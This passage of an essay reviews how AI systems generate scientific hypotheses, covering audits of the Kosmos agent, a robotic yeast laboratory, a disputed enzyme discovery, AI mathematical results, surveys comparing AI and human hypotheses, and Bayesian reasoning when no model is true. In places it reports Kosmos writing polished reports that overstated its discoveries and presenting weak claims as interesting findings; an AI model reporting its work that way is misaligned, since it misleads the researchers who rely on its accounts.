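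That verdict seems somewhat generous. A rate of 0.39% means about 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1, which would be impressive if Kosmos had picked CDO1 without seeing the data. But Kosmos had analysed the same dataset, and a search through thousands of genes will nearly always turn up a few strong correlations. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that new data would make a better test. CDO1 is a promising hypothesis that nobody has yet tested independently.

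The last hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The audit tested this in 248 patients. The 12-gene score had a concordance index of 0.613, which means that in a pair of patients, the one with the higher score relapsed first about 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Fewer than 2% of random 12-gene scores did as well, but 37% matched it on a second measure, the size of the difference in risk. The 12 genes may partly track how fast cells are dividing, as many sets of genes do, in which case Kosmos had redescribed a known pattern.

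The audit covers one system, three problems and four claims, so it cannot give a general success rate. But it shows that the reports were a poor guide to which claims would hold up, because Kosmos also presented the p53 hypothesis as an interesting discovery.

### A laboratory that runs its own experiments

A system with its own laboratory can collect new data instead of reusing old data. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* brought one such system, at Chalmers, to wide attention in October 2026. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, with Ross King as senior author) gives the technical account. The system studies baker's yeast, as Adam did, and a language model plays only a supporting part in inventing its hypotheses.

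The process started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which mutant strains tolerate which chemicals. An inductive logic programming system, which finds logical rules in such facts, produced 735 of them. One rule identifies strains that tolerate lithium unusually poorly. The system then used amino acid measurements from thousands of strains to find which rules were associated with high or low levels of each amino acid. Strains covered by the lithium rule tended to have little arginine, which suggested the testable hypothesis that feeding yeast extra arginine would help it survive lithium. The procedure yielded 1,933 hypotheses.

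The filter selected the hypothesis with the largest statistical weight for each amino acid. Language-model agents turned each hypothesis into an experiment, including a control nutrient that should not have the same effect. Laboratory robots then grew the yeast and measured the results. The table gives the outcome for nine hypotheses. "Specific" means that the control nutrient did not produce the same effect.

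| Nutrient added and source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
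| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

Six of the nine combinations had a clear effect, but only three of those effects went in the predicted direction, the number expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the system was better at finding nutrients that have an effect than at predicting the direction of that effect. Even its ability to find them is uncertain, because several control nutrients also had large effects. Only the arginine and caffeine hypothesis passed every check, including whether the added nutrient built up inside the cells.

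The system arrived at the aminoadipate hypothesis after the glutamate prediction failed. It analysed the chemical contents of the yeast from the formic acid experiments and ranked substances by how well they predicted growth. Aminoadipate ranked highest among those available in the laboratory. A new experiment showed that it partly protected yeast from formic acid, which Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had demonstrated before. The aminoadipate hypothesis was better than the glutamate one but had the same form. Whether a system can respond to failure by changing the form itself is a harder question, discussed later.

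People prepared solutions, moved some plates and data between machines, and reviewed the experiments for safety. More importantly, they decided that every hypothesis would link a nutrient to resistance to a stress. The language models did poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen claim

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. From these they picked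 out 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed the candidates to 20, and wrote a report on each.

In one report on viruses that infect bacteria, an agent noticed that the gene for an enzyme called reverse transcriptase sat next to a second gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out that the enzyme was already known and that the new observation was the pattern around it.

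The claim that the enzyme, the second gene and the repeats work together as one system is more than an unusual pattern. It is a hypothesis because it makes predictions, for example that the virus uses the repeats during infection. When Anthropic's scientists tested this, they found that an infected cell copies the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. That is encouraging, but it does not show what the system does, which is the most interesting part of the explanation, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. The result so far is a new structure built from known parts.

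Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work had already described the same pattern. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He told CNN that the two were "essentially the same finding", but he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that scientists guided the search more, and drew on more earlier knowledge, than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

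Claude may have found the pattern independently, Mestre's work may have reached Claude, or experts may have pointed the agents in the right direction. The first explanation seems quite plausible, because the pattern is in public DNA data and two careful searches could both find it. If so, Mestre found it first, but Claude still invented the hypothesis in the sense used here, because it was new to the system. Outsiders could judge much better between these explanations if Anthropic published the full instructions and logs and Mestre published his dated drafts.

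### Mathematical constructions

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a proof can establish whether a proposed object has the claimed properties. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking is relatively fast. In mathematics, AI agents have been solving several problems a month from Paul Erdős's list, some of which had been unsolved for decades.

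In 2026, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator turns each vector into another vector in a way that respects addition and scaling. Rotating ordinary space about an axis keeps every point of the axis on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space. The problem is whether every bounded operator on it (one that cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space.

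Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by building an operator on Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The paper presenting it is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar operators in the 1970s and 1980s on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space, so the general idea of such a counterexample was familiar, but a working one for Hilbert space was new.

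OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is surprising in a different way. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an AI-generated proof established that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof gives a faster method and shows that no method can do better. A program that only repeated expert opinion would have looked for ways to reach 2.

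### Rediscovery, leakage and steering

AI systems often rediscover known hypotheses. Adam's database omitted experiments that had already answered some of the questions Adam investigated, and the Kosmos prostate score may mostly measure cell division. A rediscovery still shows that a system can reach a correct hypothesis, provided the hypothesis was not in its training text or the papers it read. For a planner whose models have failed, an old hypothesis from another field may be as useful as an original one. A claim of scientific progress, however, requires a literature search.

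Leakage is harder to rule out, because a system may have read most of the answer. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist why a certain kind of parasitic DNA appears in so many species of bacteria. It proposed that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. The team had reached the same answer but had not published it. But New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had received an earlier paper by the team about how this DNA steals viral tails. When they wrote that paper, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it ignored this mistaken restriction. If so, it took a smaller step than the first reports implied, although the researchers had been held up at that step.

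The best evidence against leakage is results that did not exist when the system was trained. A cap set of 512 lists and a counterexample on Hilbert space could not have leaked, because nobody had found them yet. Nor could the effect of aminoadipate on yeast in formic acid, if Brunnsåker and colleagues are right that it was unknown. The ingredients for these results were certainly in the training text or the database, but scientists also build on what they have been taught.

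Human steering matters more in the laboratory sciences. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that systems like Anthropic's do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up two thirds of the enzyme paper's six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit, saying that they had taken a broad direction and used their own judgment about what was important, Recul reports.

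Gulluoglu and colleagues tested how much human guidance adds. They asked several systems to find out why some patients with inflammatory diseases do not respond to treatment. Kosmos worked for about eight hours, completed 111 subtasks and wrote a polished report claiming several discoveries. But it missed two important datasets and treated two others as independent, although they were nearly identical. Counting nearly the same data twice makes a hypothesis look better confirmed than it is.

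The researchers then assembled a dataset themselves and built models to predict which patients would respond. These models scored about 0.61 to 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given the same prepared dataset, Kosmos scored only 0.51 on a similar test, though many of the genes it named overlapped with those the researchers had found. Across all three problems in the study, autonomous runs mostly failed, though one system matched the human expert on one problem. The study used models from the first half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so later systems may do better. But the human-led models were not very accurate either, which suggests that predicting patient response is hard.

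Steering also does not cancel a system's contribution. A doctoral student usually gets a topic, a method and some warnings from a supervisor and can still invent a hypothesis. The system's contribution depends on whether the instructions already contained the hypothesis or ruled out most of its rivals. Researchers can check this by publishing their prompts and running them on a system without the feature they want to credit.

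### Posing a question and answering one

People chose the main question in every case described here, but the amount they left open varied a great deal.

| Case | What people specified | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on cap sets | The problem, the score and a first program | A rule for building the set |
| Invariant subspace problem | An exact yes-or-no question | The answer and the operator that proves it |
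| Yeast laboratory | The form of every hypothesis | Which nutrient and stress to combine |
| Kosmos on inflammatory disease | A goal stated in two sentences | The data, the subtasks and the genes to report |
| Anthropic's DNA search | A broad direction | Which patterns deserved a report |

Systems can clearly pose small questions. The yeast system wrote 1,933 of them, and the agents in Anthropic's search decided on their own that a row of repeats needed explaining. Generating such questions is easy once someone has supplied a template or a dataset, but choosing well among them is harder. The yeast system used statistical weight, which favours strong associations even if they would teach biologists little. In the Chalmers announcement, King says that people remain important for setting priorities and developing research programmes.

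The evidence that AI systems can answer questions is much stronger than the evidence that they can come up with them, at least where a proof or an exact score can check the answer. They have solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. No system in the cases here identified a major question nobody had asked, persuaded people that it was important, and then answered it. This may be partly because companies that want a convincing demonstration choose famous problems. People also take longer to recognise a good new question than a solution to an old one.

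New concepts are similarly rare. BACON.4 introduced conductance as a variable in 1980, but physicists already had that concept. The recent laboratory hypotheses connect known genes, drugs and nutrients, and the mathematical results construct new objects from established mathematical terms. Lavoisier's oxygen required chemists to change what they thought burning was, and none of these results requires a comparable change from biologists.

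AI systems have posed few questions of their own, but that may not seriously limit a planner. When 350 of 1,000 seeds germinate and every model predicted something else, the planner already has a question and needs an answer it can test. The shortage of new concepts could matter more, because a system that only recombines familiar parts will keep failing if the missing hypothesis needs a part that nobody has named.

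## How do AI hypotheses compare with those of scientists?

Companies and researchers publicise their systems' successes, so a list of discoveries is poor evidence of how good a typical AI hypothesis is. A fair comparison needs people and machines to work on the same questions. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far. The researchers had language models propose hypotheses for the questions behind recent papers, then asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate them.

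### Hypotheses for other people's puzzles

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from after 2023. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's hypotheses, the puzzle it addressed and some background facts. A filter then discarded cases whose background or puzzle was too close to the hypotheses. Two people checked 300 of the remaining cases for hints about the direction of the hypotheses. One found no hint in 92%, and the other found none in 82%.

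Next, 26 language models each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The other seven were reasoning models, such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each author rated five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, for feasibility (whether an experiment could test them) and for the probability that they were true. Authors also rated how willing they would be to pursue each one, from 1 to 7.

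The team invited 112,101 scientists. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The response rate was only 6%, but those who replied resembled those who did not in age, productivity, citations and earlier work involving AI.

Authors know their own puzzles better than anyone, but they knew a machine had written the hypotheses, and they rated no human ones for comparison. Their ratings therefore can't show whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones. The study directly compares people and machines only on the form and variety of their hypotheses.

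### Predicting that nothing will happen

Most scientific hypotheses predict an effect, but a substantive null hypothesis predicts the absence of an effect that people might expect. One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over about six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The researchers proposed that changing the mix would make no difference, because those feelings rest on stable identities. GPT-4o proposed that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility, while o3 proposed that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were.

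Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, and the models proposed them even less often. The table shows results for some of the models in a check on 10,000 papers.

| Source | Papers with at least one null hypothesis, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 |
| o3 | 2 |
| o1 | 1 |

No model in this check beat Llama 3.1 8B, and the reasoning models scored among the lowest, so extra reasoning did not help. Giving the models each paper's introduction with the authors' hypotheses removed did not help either.

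Bao and colleagues suspect that the training text is partly responsible, because scientists publish positive findings much more readily than negative ones. Training models to please their users might also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. Two models proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls than their versions without such training, while a third proposed 3% more. The instruction to propose "publishable" hypotheses may also have contributed, because a model that has learned what journals prefer could reasonably take it as a request for positive ones.

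A planner can easily repair part of this gap. Whenever a language model proposes that A affects B, a program can add the hypothesis that A does not affect B. It is harder to know when that hypothesis deserves a high probability. A scientist may know of three laboratories that looked for the effect and gave up without publishing, but a language model's training data will seldom mention those attempts.

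### How varied the ideas are

The team measured variety using embeddings, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Different non-reasoning models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses, with a spread of 0.15 against 0.09 on one measure, and did not differ significantly from human authors. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. This fits the earlier finding that switching language models does little to broaden AI research ideas.

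Each model answered only once per paper, so the result doesn't show how many different ideas a planner would get by asking one model about the same problem repeatedly. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) measured this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024. They had it generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in AI research, showing it the titles of its earlier ideas and telling it not to repeat them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct.

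The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total hardly grew. A planner could use such a decline to estimate when its source of proposals has run out of new ideas. The figure of 200 depends on how different two ideas must be to count as distinct, a threshold Si and colleagues set after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand. A different threshold would change the total, but it would probably still level off.

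### What scientists thought of the ideas

Average ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings on all three, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that social science has more competing theories, so a model has no standard answer to reproduce. That is plausible, but social scientists may just use the scale differently.

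Probability mattered most to whether scientists wanted to pursue an idea. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher for probability than another, they were about 0.31 points more willing to pursue it on average, other things being equal. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and one for novelty added 0.12. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated these as more probable and more feasible but less novel.

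Highly cited scientists rated the AI hypotheses about as highly as other scientists did, but were a little less willing to pursue them. They may have had less time or more projects of their own, so this isn't necessarily prejudice against AI.

### Judging human and AI ideas blind

The 2024 study by Si and colleagues directly compared the quality of human and AI ideas, which the larger survey did not. In the study, 49 researchers each wrote one idea for a project on prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide clues about who had written them. Then 79 expert reviewers scored the ideas without being told their source.

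The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. That difference was statistically significant in several tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 compared with 6.61, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

This was a notable result for a 2024 model, but the study compared the AI's best ideas with researchers' ideas that were close to their average. The AI ideas were the top picks from thousands of candidates. Most of the researchers came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

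### Carrying the ideas out

Because an idea can look good in a proposal and fail in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, could not change its central method, and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

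| Score out of 10 | Human idea, before | Human idea, after | AI idea, before | AI idea, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. They also ended lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the AI ideas were initially overrated, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

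People working on AI ideas spent less time on them, about 94 hours compared with 113, which might explain part of the drop. However, reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. Novelty scores fell although the central methods had not changed, which suggests that even experts find novelty hard to judge from a proposal alone.

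### Automated judges

Systems such as Co-Scientist rely on language models to choose among hypotheses, so it matters whether those choices match expert opinion. Experts do not agree much with each other. When Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best automated judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

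Bao and colleagues tested newer judges on far more hypotheses, but the judges' scores still matched scientists' ratings poorly. No judge's correlation was above 0.35, so its scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the ratings. Usually only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so some of the mismatch must reflect personal taste, and even an excellent judge would fall well short of a perfect correlation.

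Experts gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Taste does not explain why the judges gave so few low scores, and telling them to use extreme scores where appropriate made little difference.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36, while DeepSeek R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20. The human reviewers in 2024 had also tended to rate AI hypotheses as more novel, so the models' preference is not necessarily a bias toward machine writing. But the reviewers' preference disappeared after the experiments, which is a reason to distrust the models' preference too.

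Judges did somewhat better when they compared two hypotheses directly, as they do in a tournament. They agreed with the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, though their choices could change when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better still, reaching 69% for novelty in biology.

Bao and colleagues point out that this exceeds the 61% agreement they found between reviewers of conference papers. The figures are not directly comparable, because those reviewers were scoring whole papers, while the trained model was predicting which of two short hypotheses one person would prefer. A hypothesis that matches expert taste may also be false, and finding out takes experiments, or at least checks like those in the Kosmos audit.

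### Which findings may be out of date

All 26 models in the survey date from 2025 or earlier, so none is among the leading models of late 2026. The narrow range of the non-reasoning models is probably the least relevant finding now, because most leading models reason before they answer. The count of 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 is also likely to be out of date, although the number of different ideas a newer model can produce must still level off eventually.

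Newer judges may well agree more closely with experts. Results from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The survey also did not test systems that revise their hypotheses over many rounds or run their own experiments.

The shortage of null hypotheses seems more likely to persist. The models that reasoned most were no better at proposing them, and newer models still learn from scientific literature that under-reports negative results. A researcher could easily check this by giving current models the same puzzles. The findings about what scientists like to pursue should change more slowly, because they depend on people rather than models.

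### Causes missing from a list

People have trouble noticing what a list leaves out, even when they know the subject. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Their tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: the battery, the starting, fuel and ignition systems, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

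People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief together, and 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so the missing causes belonged under "all other problems". This group should have attributed 47% of failures to that category, but they attributed only 14%.

The rest seems to have gone to the branches still listed, roughly in proportion to their size. If someone deletes branches worth 39% and enlarges the others in proportion until they add up to 100%, "all other problems" goes from 8% to about 13%, which is almost the same as the group's answer. On average, people behaved much like a planner applying Bayes' rule to the shortened list.

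Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only 22% under "all other problems" when the full tree implied 44%. They knew that cars have ignition systems, but they failed to allow for causes they could have named if asked. Scientists seem unlikely to do better with causes that nobody has thought of yet.

Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested three possible explanations for why people's estimates for "all other problems" are too low. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may stretch the listed categories to include them, or they may trust that whoever drew up the list made it complete. Someone who counts a faulty starter as a battery problem has not really forgotten it, so their low estimate makes the mistake look bigger than it is.

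### Different and shared blind spots

People and language models often miss different hypotheses. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, no model proposed a null hypothesis in 90.6% of the cases where the surveyed authors had. When at least one model did propose a null hypothesis, the surveyed authors had done so only about 4% of the time.

One puzzle was why reports conflicted on whether gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies. The scientists proposed that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat. Gemma 3 12B proposed that the bacteria have no effect once the flies take in the same nutrients. Considering both hypotheses would be better than considering either alone.

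Some of these differences arise because scientists and language models learn from different sources. Scientists know about failed experiments and abandoned projects that were never published. A language model is trained on far more text than any scientist has read, but little of it covers this unpublished work. Scientists also favour ideas close to their own work, a bias that a model is less likely to have.

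AI models and scientists share a blind spot because both learn from journals that favour positive results. This problem may be getting worse. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts reporting no null result or hypothesis was falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and has risen since. AI may have contributed, but the timing alone cannot establish that, because researchers' topics and methods also changed over the same period.

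Both also struggle to recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it, which can compound their other weaknesses. Even if reasoning models offer a wide range of hypotheses, scientists may keep choosing the familiar and probable ones, so that research narrows anyway. Like someone looking at the shortened fault tree, a scientist choosing among five AI hypotheses may also give too little thought to what is missing.

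## What happens to a planner when none of its models is true?

A planner with no true model gives the belief that should go to the missing hypothesis to the models it has, as the people who saw the shortened fault tree did. Statisticians call the lack of a true model misspecification. More data does not fix it, and usually makes the planner more certain of one false model.

### The closest false model wins

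Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the belief goes. Under certain conditions, a planner that keeps collecting data ends up with all its belief on the models closest to the truth, even if none of them is close. The usual measure of closeness, which Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, use to extend the result to much larger sets, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

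KL(T ‖ m) = the sum of T(x) × ln[T(x) ÷ m(x)] over every possible outcome x

Here T(x) is the true probability of outcome x, m(x) is the probability that model m gives it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. For a finite list of models, Berk's result is that

P(m | the first n observations) → 0 as n grows

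for every model m whose divergence is not the smallest in the set.

A seed has only two outcomes, with true probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The model with a germination rate of 0.5 therefore has a divergence of

0.35 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.5) + 0.65 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.5) = 0.0457

The same calculation gives 0.0609 for the 0.2 model and 0.477 for the 0.8 model, so the planner will settle on 0.5.

The divergences also determine how fast this happens. If the planner starts with equal belief in two models and the outcomes occur in exactly their true proportions, the odds in favour of the closer model after n observations are e^(n × the difference between the divergences). When 350 of 1,000 seeds germinate, the odds in favour of 0.5 over 0.2 are e^(1,000 × 0.0152), or about 4 million to one. The planner is then almost certain that the germination rate is 0.5, although the true rate is 0.35.

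Small differences between samples matter a great deal here. Each seed that germinates multiplies the odds for 0.5 by 2.5, and each seed that fails multiplies them by 0.625. If 335 seeds had germinated instead of 350, which is ordinary chance variation, the planner would have favoured 0.2 by about 270 to one. Roughly a quarter of all 1,000-seed trials would leave it favouring 0.2. The planner can become very confident in one model while more data could still make it switch to the other.

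A planner's beliefs may never settle when none of its models is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, imagine someone who tosses a fair coin but considers only two models, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Both models are equally far from the truth. Yet 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives odds of 2^64 to one for the 0.8 model, and a later run of tails can reverse those odds. Berk had already shown that when several models tie for closest to the truth, belief need not converge to any fixed division among them.

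### How more data can lead to a worse decision

Suppose the planner must deliver 1,000 seedlings. Each seed costs 10 cents, and each missing seedling incurs a 2-dollar penalty. For simplicity, the example leaves out chance variation in the final sowing. The planner runs a trial in which exactly 35% of the seeds germinate, then sows the number of seeds that minimizes expected cost under its beliefs.

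| Seeds in the trial | Odds for 0.5 over 0.2 | Seeds sown for the order | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 to 1 | 5,000 | 500 dollars |
| 100 | 4.6 to 1 | 2,000 | 800 dollars |
| 1,000 | 4 million to 1 | 2,000 | 800 dollars |

After 20 seeds the planner still considers the 0.2 model plausible, so it buys enough seed to be safe if that model is right. After 100 it no longer thinks the extra seed is worth buying. It sows 2,000 seeds, gets 700 seedlings and pays for the missing 300. Someone who knew the true rate would have sown 2,857 seeds and spent 286 dollars.

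The 0.2 model is further from the truth than the 0.5 model, but acting on it leads to smaller losses. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a model predicts the outcomes, regardless of the losses its errors cause. Here, overestimating germination causes much larger losses than underestimating it, but that difference doesn't affect which model the planner favours under Bayes' rule.

The planner cannot tell any of this from the odds of 4 million to one, because Bayes' rule only compares the models with one another. If the seeds really did germinate half the time, the planner would reach almost the same odds after only 68 seeds, and it would be right to favour 0.5. Comparing the favourite with the missing model is more informative, since after 1,000 seeds the evidence favours 0.35 over 0.5 by about 7 × 10^19 to one. But the planner cannot calculate that number without already having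 the missing model, so it needs a test that compares its models with the data (the subject of the next section).

### When Bayes' rule misses the best model it has

A planner can be slow to find even the best of its models. Grünwald and van Ommen found a simple case of this in a standard task, fitting a curve that predicts Y from X. They tossed a fair coin to generate each point. On heads, X was a random number between −1 and 1, and Y was noise around zero. On tails, both X and Y were exactly zero. The best prediction of Y is therefore zero for every X, which is a flat line.

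The model set contained that flat line, along with increasingly complicated curves. Its only false assumption was that the noise is equally strong everywhere, when half the points had none. After 100 points, Bayesian averaging produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly, even though the noiseless "easy" points lie exactly on the right line and should have helped. In a larger experiment with 50 input variables, only four of which mattered, its average squared error over the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model. It also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions.

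Averaging causes the trouble, because a mixture of models can predict better than any one of them, as it did with the seeds. In the curve-fitting task, bad curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere can together imitate noise that varies from place to place. Bayes' rule favors this mixture because it gets the noise right, even though its curve is worse than the flat line.

Bayesian inference eventually recovered with 50 variables, but took much longer with 100. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables did no noticeable harm. Enlarging a model set can therefore make inference worse if the new models share the old ones' mistake.

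Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

new belief in m is proportional to P(m) × P(D | m)^η

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means the planner never learns. SafeBayes tries several values of η. For each, it predicts every data point from the ones before it and adds up the errors. It scores the models individually and averages their scores, so the total doesn't reflect any advantage a mixture has over its members. It then keeps the η with the lowest total. In the flat-line example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model set was correct, SafeBayes was usually only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference and sometimes better.

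The example shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and say that real data need further study. A lower learning rate also can't supply a missing model. With η at 0.1, the seed planner would need 10,000 seeds instead of 1,000 to become equally sure of 0.5. It would hedge for longer, which would save money in this case, but it would eventually make the same mistake.

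### The grain of truth

Researchers who study idealised agents often avoid this problem by assuming that an agent's beliefs have a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the true hypothesis a probability above zero. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent will eventually make accurate predictions about what happens under the policy it follows if its beliefs have a grain of truth, but may never do so otherwise.

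Gelb's example is an agent that believes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose the coin actually produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 15 tosses the agent has seen 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of about 65%, and the next 16 tosses are all heads. At the end of every run, it gives a probability of nearly two thirds to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. The runs keep getting longer, so it stays wrong for longer each time.

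The assumption is hardest to satisfy when the world contains other planners. For planner A to have a grain of truth, its set must include planner B's strategy. But B's strategy depends on B's beliefs about A, which depend on A's beliefs about B, and so on. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoided this regress with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Their set of environments includes some that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as the agent itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to more kinds of game. Its oracle is limit-computable, so a program can find the oracle's answers by revising its guesses until they are right, but it generally can't tell when they are.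 These results show that the assumption is consistent, but they don't give a practical planner a way to satisfy it.

A physical planner is also part of the world it is modelling, and it cannot hold an exact model of something larger than itself. A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never run. For example, a box might report the size of either the largest fully connected group in a network or the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to calculate in general, but the learner can find out which one the box reports by giving it a fully connected network. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that a set of hypotheses that people could specify and a machine could learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. Kosoy's reply seems right for planners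 in the open world, though a planner that only studies seeds has a much easier task.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a different response, called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave some things open instead of giving a probability to everything. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* discusses a sequence of digits in which every second digit is 1 and the others follow no computable pattern. No computable model describes the whole sequence, but a hypothesis that describes only every second digit can still be true and useful.

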